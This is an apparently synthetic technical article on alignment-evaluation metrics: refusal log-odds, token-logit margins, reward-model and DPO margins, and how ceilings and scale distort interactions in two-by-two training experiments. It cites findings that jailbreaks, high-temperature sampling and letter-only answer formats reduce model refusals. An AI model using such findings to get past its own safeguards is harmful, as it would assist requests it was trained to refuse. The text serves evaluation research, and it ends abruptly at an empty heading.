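# Continuous log-probability metrics and binary judged compliance in alignment evaluations

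## What alignment evaluations measure and what an interaction is

An alignment evaluation tests whether a language model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by declining to help with a crime. Evaluators assemble a set of prompts, run the model on them and score the result. The score can be continuous, a number computed from the model's probabilities that rises smoothly as the model becomes more likely to refuse. It can also be binary, a pass or fail given to each finished reply by a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Both scores measure the same process, but the continuous score is taken at an earlier stage.

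### From token logits to a pass rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request for help in building a phishing website. A language model answers such a request one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the first position in the reply, the model computes a raw score, the token logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose only two openings were possible, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the token logit of "Sorry" was higher by 2. The probability of "Sorry" would then be e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Token logits of 12 and 10 give the same probability as 3 and 1, so the absolute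 level of the scores doesn't affect the reply.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 50%, 88% and 98% have log-odds of 0, about 2 and about 4. In the two-token case, the log-odds equal the difference between the two tokens' logits. Log-odds also stretch the ends of the percentage scale, so the ten points from 88% to 98% span about the same distance in log-odds as the 38 points from 50% to 88%.

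Real replies can open in thousands of ways, so researchers list tokens that typically open refusals or compliant replies. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a refusal list of eight tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "unable", and a compliance list that includes "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Such lists are rough, since "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be glad to". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the longer opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies from a small Llama model. An evaluator who measures only the opening gets a graded score, such as refusal log-odds, the log-odds that the reply opens with a token typical of refusals. This score shows how strongly the model leans towards such an opening, but not what it would have written afterwards.

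To produce a reply, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At 88%, the model refuses the phishing request about seven times in eight. A reader can't tell the probability from a single reply, because a refusal that had a 55% chance reads just like one that had a 99% chance.

The odds also depend on temperature, a setting that divides the token logits before they are converted to probabilities. At temperature 2 the gap of 2 shrinks to 1 and "Sorry" falls to 73%; at temperature 0.5 the gap grows to 4 and "Sorry" rises to 98%. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so the reply opens the same way whether that token's probability at temperature 1 is 51% or 98%. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding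 and sampled replies to them at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts yielded at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

Labels also flip at ordinary settings, not only at extreme ones like temperature 2. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with 20 combinations of temperature (from 0 to 1) and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label on a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time. Sampling does not explain all the flips, since between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature 0. Larsen attributes these to small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic and to noise in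 the grader.

The grader now reads the reply and reduces it to a label. Larsen's graders put about 11% of Llama's replies in a middle category, for replies that gave limited information with warnings attached. A pass-or-fail scheme has to count each of these as a pass or a fail. The label also leaves out how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracked the balance between compliance-type and refusal-type token logits at each step while models answered jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has rewritten to get past a refusal. One attack succeeded at similar rates on a Llama model (55.0% of harmful requests) and a Qwen model (58.3%), but the two models were 0.57 apart on the paper's map of trajectories. A distance of 1 along either axis of that map is the gap between harmful requests and harmless ones rewritten in the same way.

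The grader's label can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the grader from the true criterion for success, which evaluators want to know about but the grader only approximates. Judged compliance is the share of replies that the grader labels as complying with a harmful request. The failure rate is the share of replies that are actually harmful or misaligned, however the grader labels them. A failure rate calculated from the grader's labels is an *observed* failure rate.

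Both are averages over prompts, so they also lose information about which prompts failed. A rate of 20% may mean that 20 requests in 100 always get through, or that each of the 100 gets through one time in five. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success rates across prompts changed a great deal as temperature rose.

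The measured failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. Some evaluators sample many replies to each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any reply fails. One of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined sampled 392 replies per prompt. With that many replies, a prompt with a 1% chance of failure per reply has a 98% chance of counting as a failure.

If every reply to a harmful request is either a refusal or a failure, the refusal and failure rates add up to 100%. A model that refuses 98% of the time fails 2% of the time, and the log-odds are about 4 for refusal and −4 for failure. A model near the refusal ceiling is therefore also near the failure floor, where refusing more often can barely change either rate.

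### Training choices

Developers start with a base model, which has been trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. They can then use several methods to improve its behavior.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on example conversations containing the replies they want, including refusals. Each update makes the model more likely to produce text like the examples, token by token.

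In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score how good a reply is. The language model then generates its own replies, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce replies that score well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of paired choices but needs no reward model. It directly adjusts the language model's probabilities to widen the margin between the preferred reply and the rejected one.

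Developers can also intervene earlier, by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text or to its final stretch, called midtraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The base model picked the misaligned action on 45% of test questions without the added documents and on 9% with them.

Each of these is a training choice that a developer can switch on or off while holding the rest of the recipe fixed.

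### The two-by-two experiment

Two training choices, A and B, make four possible models: one with neither, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with both. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace its theory to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who worked on agricultural experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose the four models refuse harmful requests at these rates:

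| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 40% | 60% |
| **With A** | 70% | 80% |

Choice A adds 30 percentage points when B is absent and 20 when B is present. Its main effect is the average of the two, 25 points. Choice B adds 20 points without A and 10 with it, so its main effect is 15 points.

The interaction is the effect of one choice when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. Write p00 for the rate with neither choice, p10 for A alone, p01 for B alone and p11 for both. The effect of A with B present is p11 − p01, its effect without B is p10 − p00, and subtracting the second from the first gives

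**interaction = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00**

Here the interaction is 80 − 70 − 60 + 40 = −10 points. Starting from B instead of A gives the same formula. If the effects of the two choices had added up, the model with both would have refused 90% of the time instead of 80%.

Medical statisticians use this formula for any yes-or-no outcome, as Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, do for patients who receive two treatments. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call a positive result super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. Their main example is lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with or around asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both, an interaction of +2.99 points. (Counted as ratios of risk, the same four numbers give a negative interaction,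 a dependence on scale that also affects refusal rates.)

The sign of an interaction also depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals or failures. If the table above recorded failures, its entries would be 60%, 30%, 40% and 20%, and the interaction would be 20 − 30 − 40 + 60 = +10, even though the models behaved the same way. The sign changes because fewer refusals than expected means more failures than expected, so a reader needs to know which outcome was counted to interpret the interaction.

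Some authors divide the interaction by two before reporting it. Walwyn and colleagues explain that Yates did this partly so that an experiment would estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effects. The undivided interaction therefore has twice the standard error of a main effect, and estimating it equally precisely takes about four times as much data. According to Walter and Belo, clinical trials are often too small for this, and an alignment experiment with a few hundred prompts per model can easily be too small as well.

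### Why the interaction matters to a developer

The next three experiments all start at a 20% refusal rate and end at 80%:

| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either choice suffices | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | −60 |
| Effects add up | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| Both choices are needed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | +60 |

In all three rows, the last model scores 60 points higher than the first, and A and B each have a main effect of 30 points. Only the interaction distinguishes the cases, which call for different decisions. If either choice is enough, the developer can drop the more expensive one without losing any of the gain on this test, or keep it as a backup. If both are needed, dropping either one loses the whole gain.

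Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) faced a question of this kind in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They midtrained models on documents about a charter with seven rules for a fictional shipping dispatcher, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. On those five, models reached the test's maximum compliance score with or without the midtraining documents. On the two rules not demonstrated in fine-tuning, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model.

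Fine-tuning may well make the documents redundant wherever it supplies demonstrations. But on the five demonstrated rules, both sets of models were already at the top of the scale, so no further effect of the documents would have been visible even if they had made the models' leanings much stronger. A ceiling can make two choices that act independently look like substitutes for each other. A pass mark that a model reaches only when both choices push in the same direction can make independent choices look as if each works only with the other. A grader's mistakes can also distort any of the four rates used to calculate the interaction.

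## How the graded measures are calculated

An evaluator can measure a model's behavior without a grader by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. How much they can measure this way depends on their access to the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can see the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A company that sells access to a model may return only the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely tokens at each position, or only the finished text.

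### Refusal log-odds

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wanted a quick substitute for generating every reply in full and checking whether it was a refusal. For each family of models they picked the tokens most likely to begin a refusal. One token was enough for the Gemma, Yi and Llama models. The Qwen models needed two, which begin "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The evaluator adds up the probabilities of these tokens at the first position of the reply to get P, then takes the log-odds:

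**refusal log-odds = ln(P/(1 − P))**

If "I" has a probability of 0.90 and "As" has 0.05, their sum P is 0.95 and the refusal log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If further training raises P to 0.999, the log-odds rise to 6.9. Arditi and colleagues chose log-odds because they spread out probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same formula on models that take images as well as text, to detect shifts too small to change the refusal rate.

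Averaging log-odds across prompts gives a different result from averaging probabilities and then converting the mean to log-odds. For example, two prompts with refusal probabilities of 50% and 99.9% have log-odds of 0 and 6.9. The mean of these log-odds is about 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. The mean of the two probabilities is 75%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.1. An evaluator who reports "average refusal log-odds" should therefore say whether the averaging was done before or after the conversion to log-odds.

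The token list has to suit the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) found that, on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, "I" opened 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. But there were about nine times as many other replies as refusals, so roughly 13% of the replies opening with "I" were not refusals.

The formula compares refusing tokens with every other token, including ones that signal neither refusal nor compliance. Another method compares a refusing list with a complying list. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* combines the tokens in each of its lists by log-sum-exp, which means raising *e* to the power of each token's logit, adding the results and taking the logarithm. The difference between the two lists' values is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose refusing tokens have a combined probability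 of 0.60, complying tokens 0.10 and everything else 0.30. The refusal log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4, while the difference between the lists is ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8.

Whole phrases are less ambiguous than single tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a fixed set of refusal phrases, multiplies the token probabilities within each phrase, and adds up the results. No phrase in the set should begin with another, or the sum counts some replies twice. Multiplication favours short phrases. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token phrase has a probability of 0.64 and an eight-token phrase 0.17. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared languages that their models split into tokens very differently, so they also divided each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens and kept the highest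 result. Both phrases in the example then score ln 0.8, or about −0.22. This reduces the bias against long phrases, but an evaluator can no longer convert the result into the probability of a refusal because it is an average per token.

An evaluator can calculate the refusal log-odds exactly from the full token logits, but can calculate only a range from a list of the top 20 probabilities. Suppose the refusing token "I" has probability 0.90, the other 19 listed tokens are non-refusing and total 0.07, and the remaining 0.03 is hidden. P then lies between 0.90 and 0.93, and the log-odds lie between 2.2 and 2.6. The range widens as P approaches 1. With "I" at 0.999 and a hidden remainder of 0.0009, the log-odds lie between 6.9 and 9.2. The log-odds can't be calculated from the text of a single reply, but an evaluator can estimate them by sampling many replies to the same prompt and counting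 how many open with a refusing token.

### A trained refusal token

Developers can avoid the ambiguity of "I" by giving the model a token used only to mark refusals. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on examples in which every refusal began with a refusal token and every other reply began with a response token. The model then assigns a probability to the refusal token before it writes any ordinary text. The user picks a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the software inserts the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds T.

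If the refusal token's probability is 0.30, the software inserts the token at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. The user can therefore change the refusal rate without retraining the model, while the graded measure stays at 0.30, or −0.85 in log-odds. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals and refusals of incomplete questions. In one scheme, they added the five probabilities before applying the threshold.

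The measure uses only one token's probability, but the model must first be trained to produce refusal tokens. In a two-by-two experiment, all four models would need this training, which could alter the effects under study because its examples also teach refusal. Jain and colleagues also caution that the probability may be poorly calibrated and that a model may not refuse after producing a refusal token.

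### Token-logit margins between word lists

All these scores describe the start of a reply, but a model can begin with "Sure" and refuse two sentences later. The measure that Park and colleagues used to follow jailbreaks can be taken at every step. Their lists contain 26 refusing words and phrases, including "I can't", "policy" and "illegal", and 21 complying ones, including "Certainly", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". The software breaks the phrases into single tokens, about 50 per list for Llama. At each step it averages the ten highest token logits in each list and subtracts:

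**logit margin = mean of top ten complying token logits − mean of top ten refusing token logits**

A positive margin means a lean towards compliance, the opposite of the sign convention for refusal log-odds. Evaluators can use the margin before the first token, its average over the reply, or the first step at which it turns negative.

The margin compares average token logits rather than total probabilities, so it can favor compliance even when a refusing token is more likely to come next. For example, if each list had only two tokens, with logits of 10 and 2 for the refusing tokens and 7 for both complying tokens, the averages would be 6 and 7, and the margin would be +1, on the side of compliance. But a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, and *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000 while *e*⁷ is about 1,100, so a refusing token would be about ten times as likely to come next as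 a complying one. The unlikely refusing token lowers its list's average but barely affects what the model writes. Zero on this scale therefore doesn't mark the point where refusing and complying are equally likely. On Llama, the margin before the first token averaged +1.45 under an attack that succeeded on only 5% of requests.

The value also depends on the words in the lists. For the same 60 Llama prompts, the average margin before the first token was +1.55 with the original lists, +4.00 with more complying words, −0.43 with more refusing words and −2.61 with a minimal list. However, all the versions separated successful attacks from failed ones about equally well.

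This measure needs more access to the model than refusal log-odds do. An evaluator needs either all the token logits or an interface that returns log-probabilities for tokens the evaluator names. Log-probabilities work because the conversion subtracts the same amount from every token logit, which leaves differences unchanged. The top 20 log-probabilities are not enough, since most of the listed words are unlikely at any given step. When Park and colleagues limited their calculation to the top 20 tokens, only about 3% of the refusing tokens remained visible, and the sign of the margin matched the true sign at 52% to 58% of steps.

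### Log-probability differences between answer options

Misalignment often has nothing to do with refusal. A test may describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action, and the evaluator can measure how strongly the model leans towards the aligned one:

**option difference = ln P(aligned option) − ln P(misaligned option)**

In the simplest form, each option has a letter, and the evaluator reads the letters' probabilities at the first position of the reply. The top 20 probabilities will normally include both letters. If the aligned option is A with a probability of 0.60 and the misaligned option is B with 0.12, the difference in log-probability is ln 5, or 1.6. Models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so evaluators can ask each question twice with the options swapped. If the difference is 1.6 when the aligned option is A and 0.4 when it is B, the average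 of 1.0 reflects the content, and the deviation of 0.6 in either direction reflects the letter.

Asking a model to reply with only a letter can make it less likely to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues measured letter probabilities on questions that tested hazardous knowledge, rather than a choice between aligned and misaligned actions. On questions that Llama usually refused when it had to answer in its own words, telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability that its first token began a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. An option difference therefore shows which answer a model favours under a format that discourages refusal.

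The evaluator can instead compare the full text of the two options by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each, but this total penalises longer texts. Suppose the aligned option has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the misaligned option has 12 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −20 and −14.4, a difference of −5.6 in favour of the misaligned option. Per token, the difference is +0.2 in favour of the aligned one. Both figures are valid, since the total shows which exact text the model is more likely to produce and the average removes the penalty for length. But an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose which option the measure favours. Full-text scoring also needs the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies, so the total is unknown if even one token falls outside the top 20.

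### Reward-model margins

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning the scores of two replies into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

**P(first reply preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))**

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The margin r₁ − r₂ is therefore the log-odds of the preference. Scores of 1.2 and −0.8 give a margin of 2 and a predicted preference of 88%. A margin of 3 gives 95%. During training, the penalty for each pair is −ln of the probability given to the reply that the person actually chose, so it falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at a margin of 2.

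Only the margin between two scores has this meaning. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on its own therefore doesn't show whether a reply is excellent or terrible. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before anyone uses a single score as a probability. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem when comparing several reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), so they shifted the scores to give each model the same average on the test data.

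The unit of the margin comes from an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general one, and one step sets the scale of a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) to 1. With a scale of 2, a margin of 3 would mean a preference of 82% instead of 95%. Doubling all the scores after training has the same effect, because each margin then represents half as much as the formula implies. Evaluators can check the unit by comparing predicted preferences with people's choices, as the Anthropic researchers did. Their model trained only on helpfulness was well calibrated, while the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

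A separate reward model gives a fixed pair of replies the same margin regardless of which model is being tested. To learn about the four models in a two-by-two experiment, the evaluator therefore has to score replies that those models wrote. One way is to compare each reply with the same reference reply. If the reference scores 0.5 and two models' replies score 1.5 and 2.5, the margins are 1 and 2, and the replies are predicted to be preferred to the reference 73% and 88% of the time. For this, the evaluator needs only text from the tested models and access to the reward model.

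### Margins implied by DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model trained with DPO contains a reward model of its own. The implied reward of a reply depends on how much likelier the reply has become compared with a reference model, usually the model as it stood before DPO. For a preferred reply with probability p₁ under the trained model and q₁ under the reference model, and a rejected reply with probabilities p₂ and q₂, the margin is

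**DPO margin = β × [ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)]**

The constant β sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the reference. The full reward formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected replies log-probabilities of −42 and −48, and the trained model gives them −40 and −52. The preferred reply has gained 2 and the rejected reply has lost 4, so the gap between them has grown by 6. Multiplying this by a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.6, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference of 65%. With a β of 0.5, the margin is 3 and the preference is 95%. An evaluator can also calculate the change in the gap for a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, but that training doesn't provide a value for β.

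Length also matters here because the calculation sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, as Lambert notes. A gain of 0.05 per token adds 1 to the bracket for a 20-token reply and 10 for a 200-token reply.

The margin can grow even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. If the trained model had given the two replies log-probabilities of −50 and −62, the bracket would still be −8 − (−14), or 6, although the preferred reply would be about 3,000 times less likely than before. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a known side effect of DPO, in which both replies lose probability and the model moves towards text that is in neither.

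The reference model needs particular care in a two-by-two experiment. Let A be the addition of midtraining documents and B be DPO, with β at 0.1, and suppose that ln p₁ − ln p₂ takes these values in the four models:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln p₁ − ln p₂ | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Margin, with "neither" as the reference for all | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Margin, with each model's own pre-DPO version as its reference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

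The interaction is zero in both rows of margins, and it is always the same under either choice of reference. But midtraining has an effect of 0.3 in the first row and none in the second, where the reference model already includes that effect and the subtraction removes it. An evaluator who takes the margins from the DPO training logs, where the reference is each model's own starting point, could conclude that midtraining did nothing.

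The evaluator needs β and the log-probability of every token in both replies under the trained model and the reference model. In practice, this requires the weights of both models.

### Scores given to the text

A grader can also return a number, such as a harmfulness score from 1 to 10. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) provides prompted language-model graders that return either a yes-or-no answer or a numerical score. Such a score has many levels, but it measures a single reply, which doesn't reveal the model's tendency. The levels also have no fixed spacing, so the step from 2 to 3 may be a larger change in harm than the step from 8 to 9.

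A language-model grader's token probabilities can be confused with those of the tested model. Arditi and colleagues used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label each finished reply as safe or unsafe. If such a classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to "unsafe", that is its confidence in the label, and the tested model may have been unlikely to write that reply. Reward-model scores also rate finished text, even though the Bradley-Terry formula expresses their margins in log-odds.

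### Why a margin of 3 has no common meaning

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | What a value of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal log-odds | Probabilities of the listed tokens at the first position; the top 20 give a range | A 95% chance that the reply opens with a listed token |
| Log-odds of a trained refusal token | Special training, then one token's probability | A 95% probability on the refusal token |
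| Logit margin between word lists | All token logits, or log-probabilities of named tokens | Complying token logits are higher by 3 on average; no fixed probability |
| Option difference, total | Log-probabilities of both options | The aligned option is 20 times as likely as the misaligned one |
| Option difference, per token | Log-probabilities of both options | An average gap of 3 per token; the odds depend on length |
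| Reward-model margin | Text from the tested model, and a reward model | A predicted preference of 95% |
| DPO margin | Log-probabilities of both replies under two models, and β | A predicted preference of 95%; at β = 0.1, the odds between the replies have grown by a factor of e³⁰ |

Several of these measures are log-odds, so a value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in each of them. But the odds are for different events: the first token of a reply, a choice between two fixed answers, or a person's preference between two texts. No formula converts one into another. For example, a model could have refusal log-odds of 3 on a prompt while a reward model scored its refusal only 0.5 higher than a compliant reply, and both figures could be right.

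Even the same formula can give values on different scales for two models. Under one of the attacks that Park and colleagues tested, the logit margin before the first token averaged 4.43 on Llama for harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless requests in the same format, a gap of about 2.1. On Qwen the averages were 7.86 and 12.52, a gap of about 4.7. A rise of 3 from the harmful average would take Llama well past its harmless average but would cover less than two thirds of the gap on Qwen. Park and colleagues therefore divide by this gap before they compare models. Training can also change the gap, so an evaluator may need to check it before subtracting margins, even between four versions of one model.

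## How thresholds and ceilings change an interaction, by calculation

If one evaluator measures refusal log-odds and another measures refusal rates on the same four models, they can disagree about whether two training choices interact, even if neither makes a mistake. The calculations here show why, assuming that every reply is either a refusal or a failure, that the grader labels every reply correctly, and that each model gives enough replies for sampling error to be negligible.

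Suppose each model has a hidden score, its leaning towards refusal, and training choices add to that score. The refusal rate is an S-shaped function of the score, which rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. If the hidden score is the log-odds, the function is the logistic curve:

**refusal rate = 1/(1 + e^−score)**

One extra unit of score raises the refusal rate from 50% to 73%, but if the rate is already 98.2%, the same unit raises it only to 99.3%. Many everyday measurements are also related by a curve. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 km/h instead of 60 saves only about 14.

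### Three cases with a perfect grader

In the first case, A and B each add 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present.

| Created | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28.0 points |

Choice A raises the refusal rate by 38 points on its own, but by only 10 when B is already present. A developer who saw only the refusal rates would conclude that the two choices largely duplicate each other, although they act independently on the hidden score.

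The effects could not have added up in percentage points, because 50 + 38.1 + 38.1 is 126.2, and a rate cannot exceed 100%. This gives a quick check for a ceiling. If the rates for A alone and B alone add up to more than 100% plus the rate with neither, the interaction in points will be negative whatever the rate with both.

The −28 points correctly describe how often the models refused. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interpreting an interaction in terms of the observed data. The error is treating the interaction as a fact about the underlying process, which here is the effect of training on the model's leaning.

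The second case starts from refusal rates that show no interaction at all.

| Erased | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 70% | 84% | 84% | 98% | 0 points |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 3.89 | +1.42 |

Choice A adds 14 percentage points with or without B. In log-odds, it adds 0.81 alone and 2.23 with B, so the choices reinforce each other on that scale. Without B, A cuts failures from 30% to 16%, a little under half, while with B it cuts them from 16% to 2%, or by seven-eighths. The gain in percentage points is the same in both cases because the synergy on the hidden score is just large enough to offset the flattening of the curve.

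In the third case the synergy is larger, but the curve is also much flatter.

| Reversed | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | +3 |
| Refusal rate | 73.11% | 95.26% | 95.26% | 99.97% | −17.4 points |

Choice A raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 on its own and by 5 when combined with B, but it raises the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on its own and by less than 5 with B. The two choices are therefore synergistic on the hidden score but look redundant in the refusal rates. A stronger synergy would not have changed this, because even a model that always refused with both choices in place would have given an interaction of −17.4 points.

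### The same choices on easier and harder tests

The sign of the interaction in percentage points also depends on the models' starting rate. In each row of the next table, A and B each add 2 to the log-odds and do not interact on that scale. The last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

| Starting log-odds | Neither | A or B alone | Both | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | +28.0 |
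| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28.0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | −8.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% | −1.3 |

An evaluator who tested four models on difficult jailbreaks might get the first row and report that A and B work best together. Testing the same models on plainly worded harmful requests might give the third row, and the evaluator would report that either choice alone produces most of the effect. The interaction almost vanishes in the last row only because the rate is already so near its limit that neither choice can change it much.

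### Which interactions survive a change of scale

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes the general problem for research on memory. In its hypothetical experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other, which is an interaction. This doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the share of correct answers is only an indirect sign of the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four rising curves that could connect the two. With a straight line and one of the bent curves, the interaction also held for quality. With another bent curve it disappeared, and with the last it reversed. Memory was better in one condition and declined over time under all four curves, so only the comparison of forgetting rates depended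 on the curve.

An interaction is removable if some change of scale would eliminate it while keeping the values in the same order. The change may alter the distances between values. All the nonzero interactions in the tables so far are removable. When both choices have an effect, such a change can also create an interaction where there was none, as the second case showed.

A crossover interaction is one in which an effect changes direction. Suppose A raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60% without B, but lowers it from 80% to 70% with B:

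| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 40% | 80% |
| **With A** | 60% | 70% |

The interaction is 70 − 60 − 80 + 40 = −30 points, or −1.35 in log-odds. It is also negative on every other order-preserving scale. Any such scale keeps 60% above 40% and 70% below 80%, so A's effect is positive without B and negative with B, and the second effect minus the first is always negative. The evaluator has to check the effects of both A and B for a change of direction, because B raises the refusal rate in both rows of this table and a graph of B's effects alone would show no crossing.

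Crossovers may be uncommon among training choices that developers already know are useful. In *Interactions between Polygenic Scores and Environments*, Domingue, Trejo and colleagues (2020) distinguish environments that act as a "dimmer", making genetic effects larger or smaller, from those that act as a "lens", reversing them. They expect environments with large effects of their own to be mostly dimmers. If training choices follow the same pattern, two methods that each reliably increase refusal will usually produce a removable interaction.

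Some interactions fall between removable and crossover because a choice has exactly no effect in one of the two conditions. The earlier example in which both choices were needed, with refusal rates of 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, is one of these. No order-preserving scale can remove that interaction, because equal rates stay equal and 80% stays above 20%. But if the middle two rates were really 20.1%, some order-preserving scale could remove it. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable", because they depend on evidence that an effect is exactly zero. They warn against taking that evidence from a condition that is too easy or too hard, since real differences are very difficult to detect there. The shipping-dispatcher models that scored the maximum with or without midtraining documents were in a condition that was too easy.

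Loftus points out that knowing the curve is S-shaped generally helps an evaluator no more than knowing that it rises, because such a curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another. It does help if the evaluator also knows that all four rates lie on the upper part, where the curve only flattens, as the logistic curve does everywhere above 50%. Then, if both choices raise the refusal rate and the interaction in points is zero or positive, the interaction on the hidden score must be positive. The second case is an example, and its conclusion doesn't depend on the curve being exactly logistic. A negative interaction in points remains ambiguous, since it could come from independence (the first case), synergy (the third) or real redundancy.

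An experiment with three amounts of each choice can sometimes rule out additive effects without any crossover. The refusal rates in this table adapt an example by Loftus:

| | No preference training | Some | Much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No documents** | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| **Some documents** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **Many documents** | 50% | 70% | 90% |

More of either choice always raises the rate, but no change of scale can make their effects additive. Many documents plus some preference training (70%) scores higher than some documents plus much preference training (65%), and some documents alone (45%) scores higher than some preference training alone (35%). If the effects were additive on some scale, we could add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, so many documents alone would score higher than much preference training alone. But their rates are 50% and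 55%. If the 55% had been 40%, the data would have passed this test, which measurement theorists call double cancellation, and a change of scale could have removed the interaction. The test requires the developer to train nine models instead of four.

### How often researchers overlook the distinction

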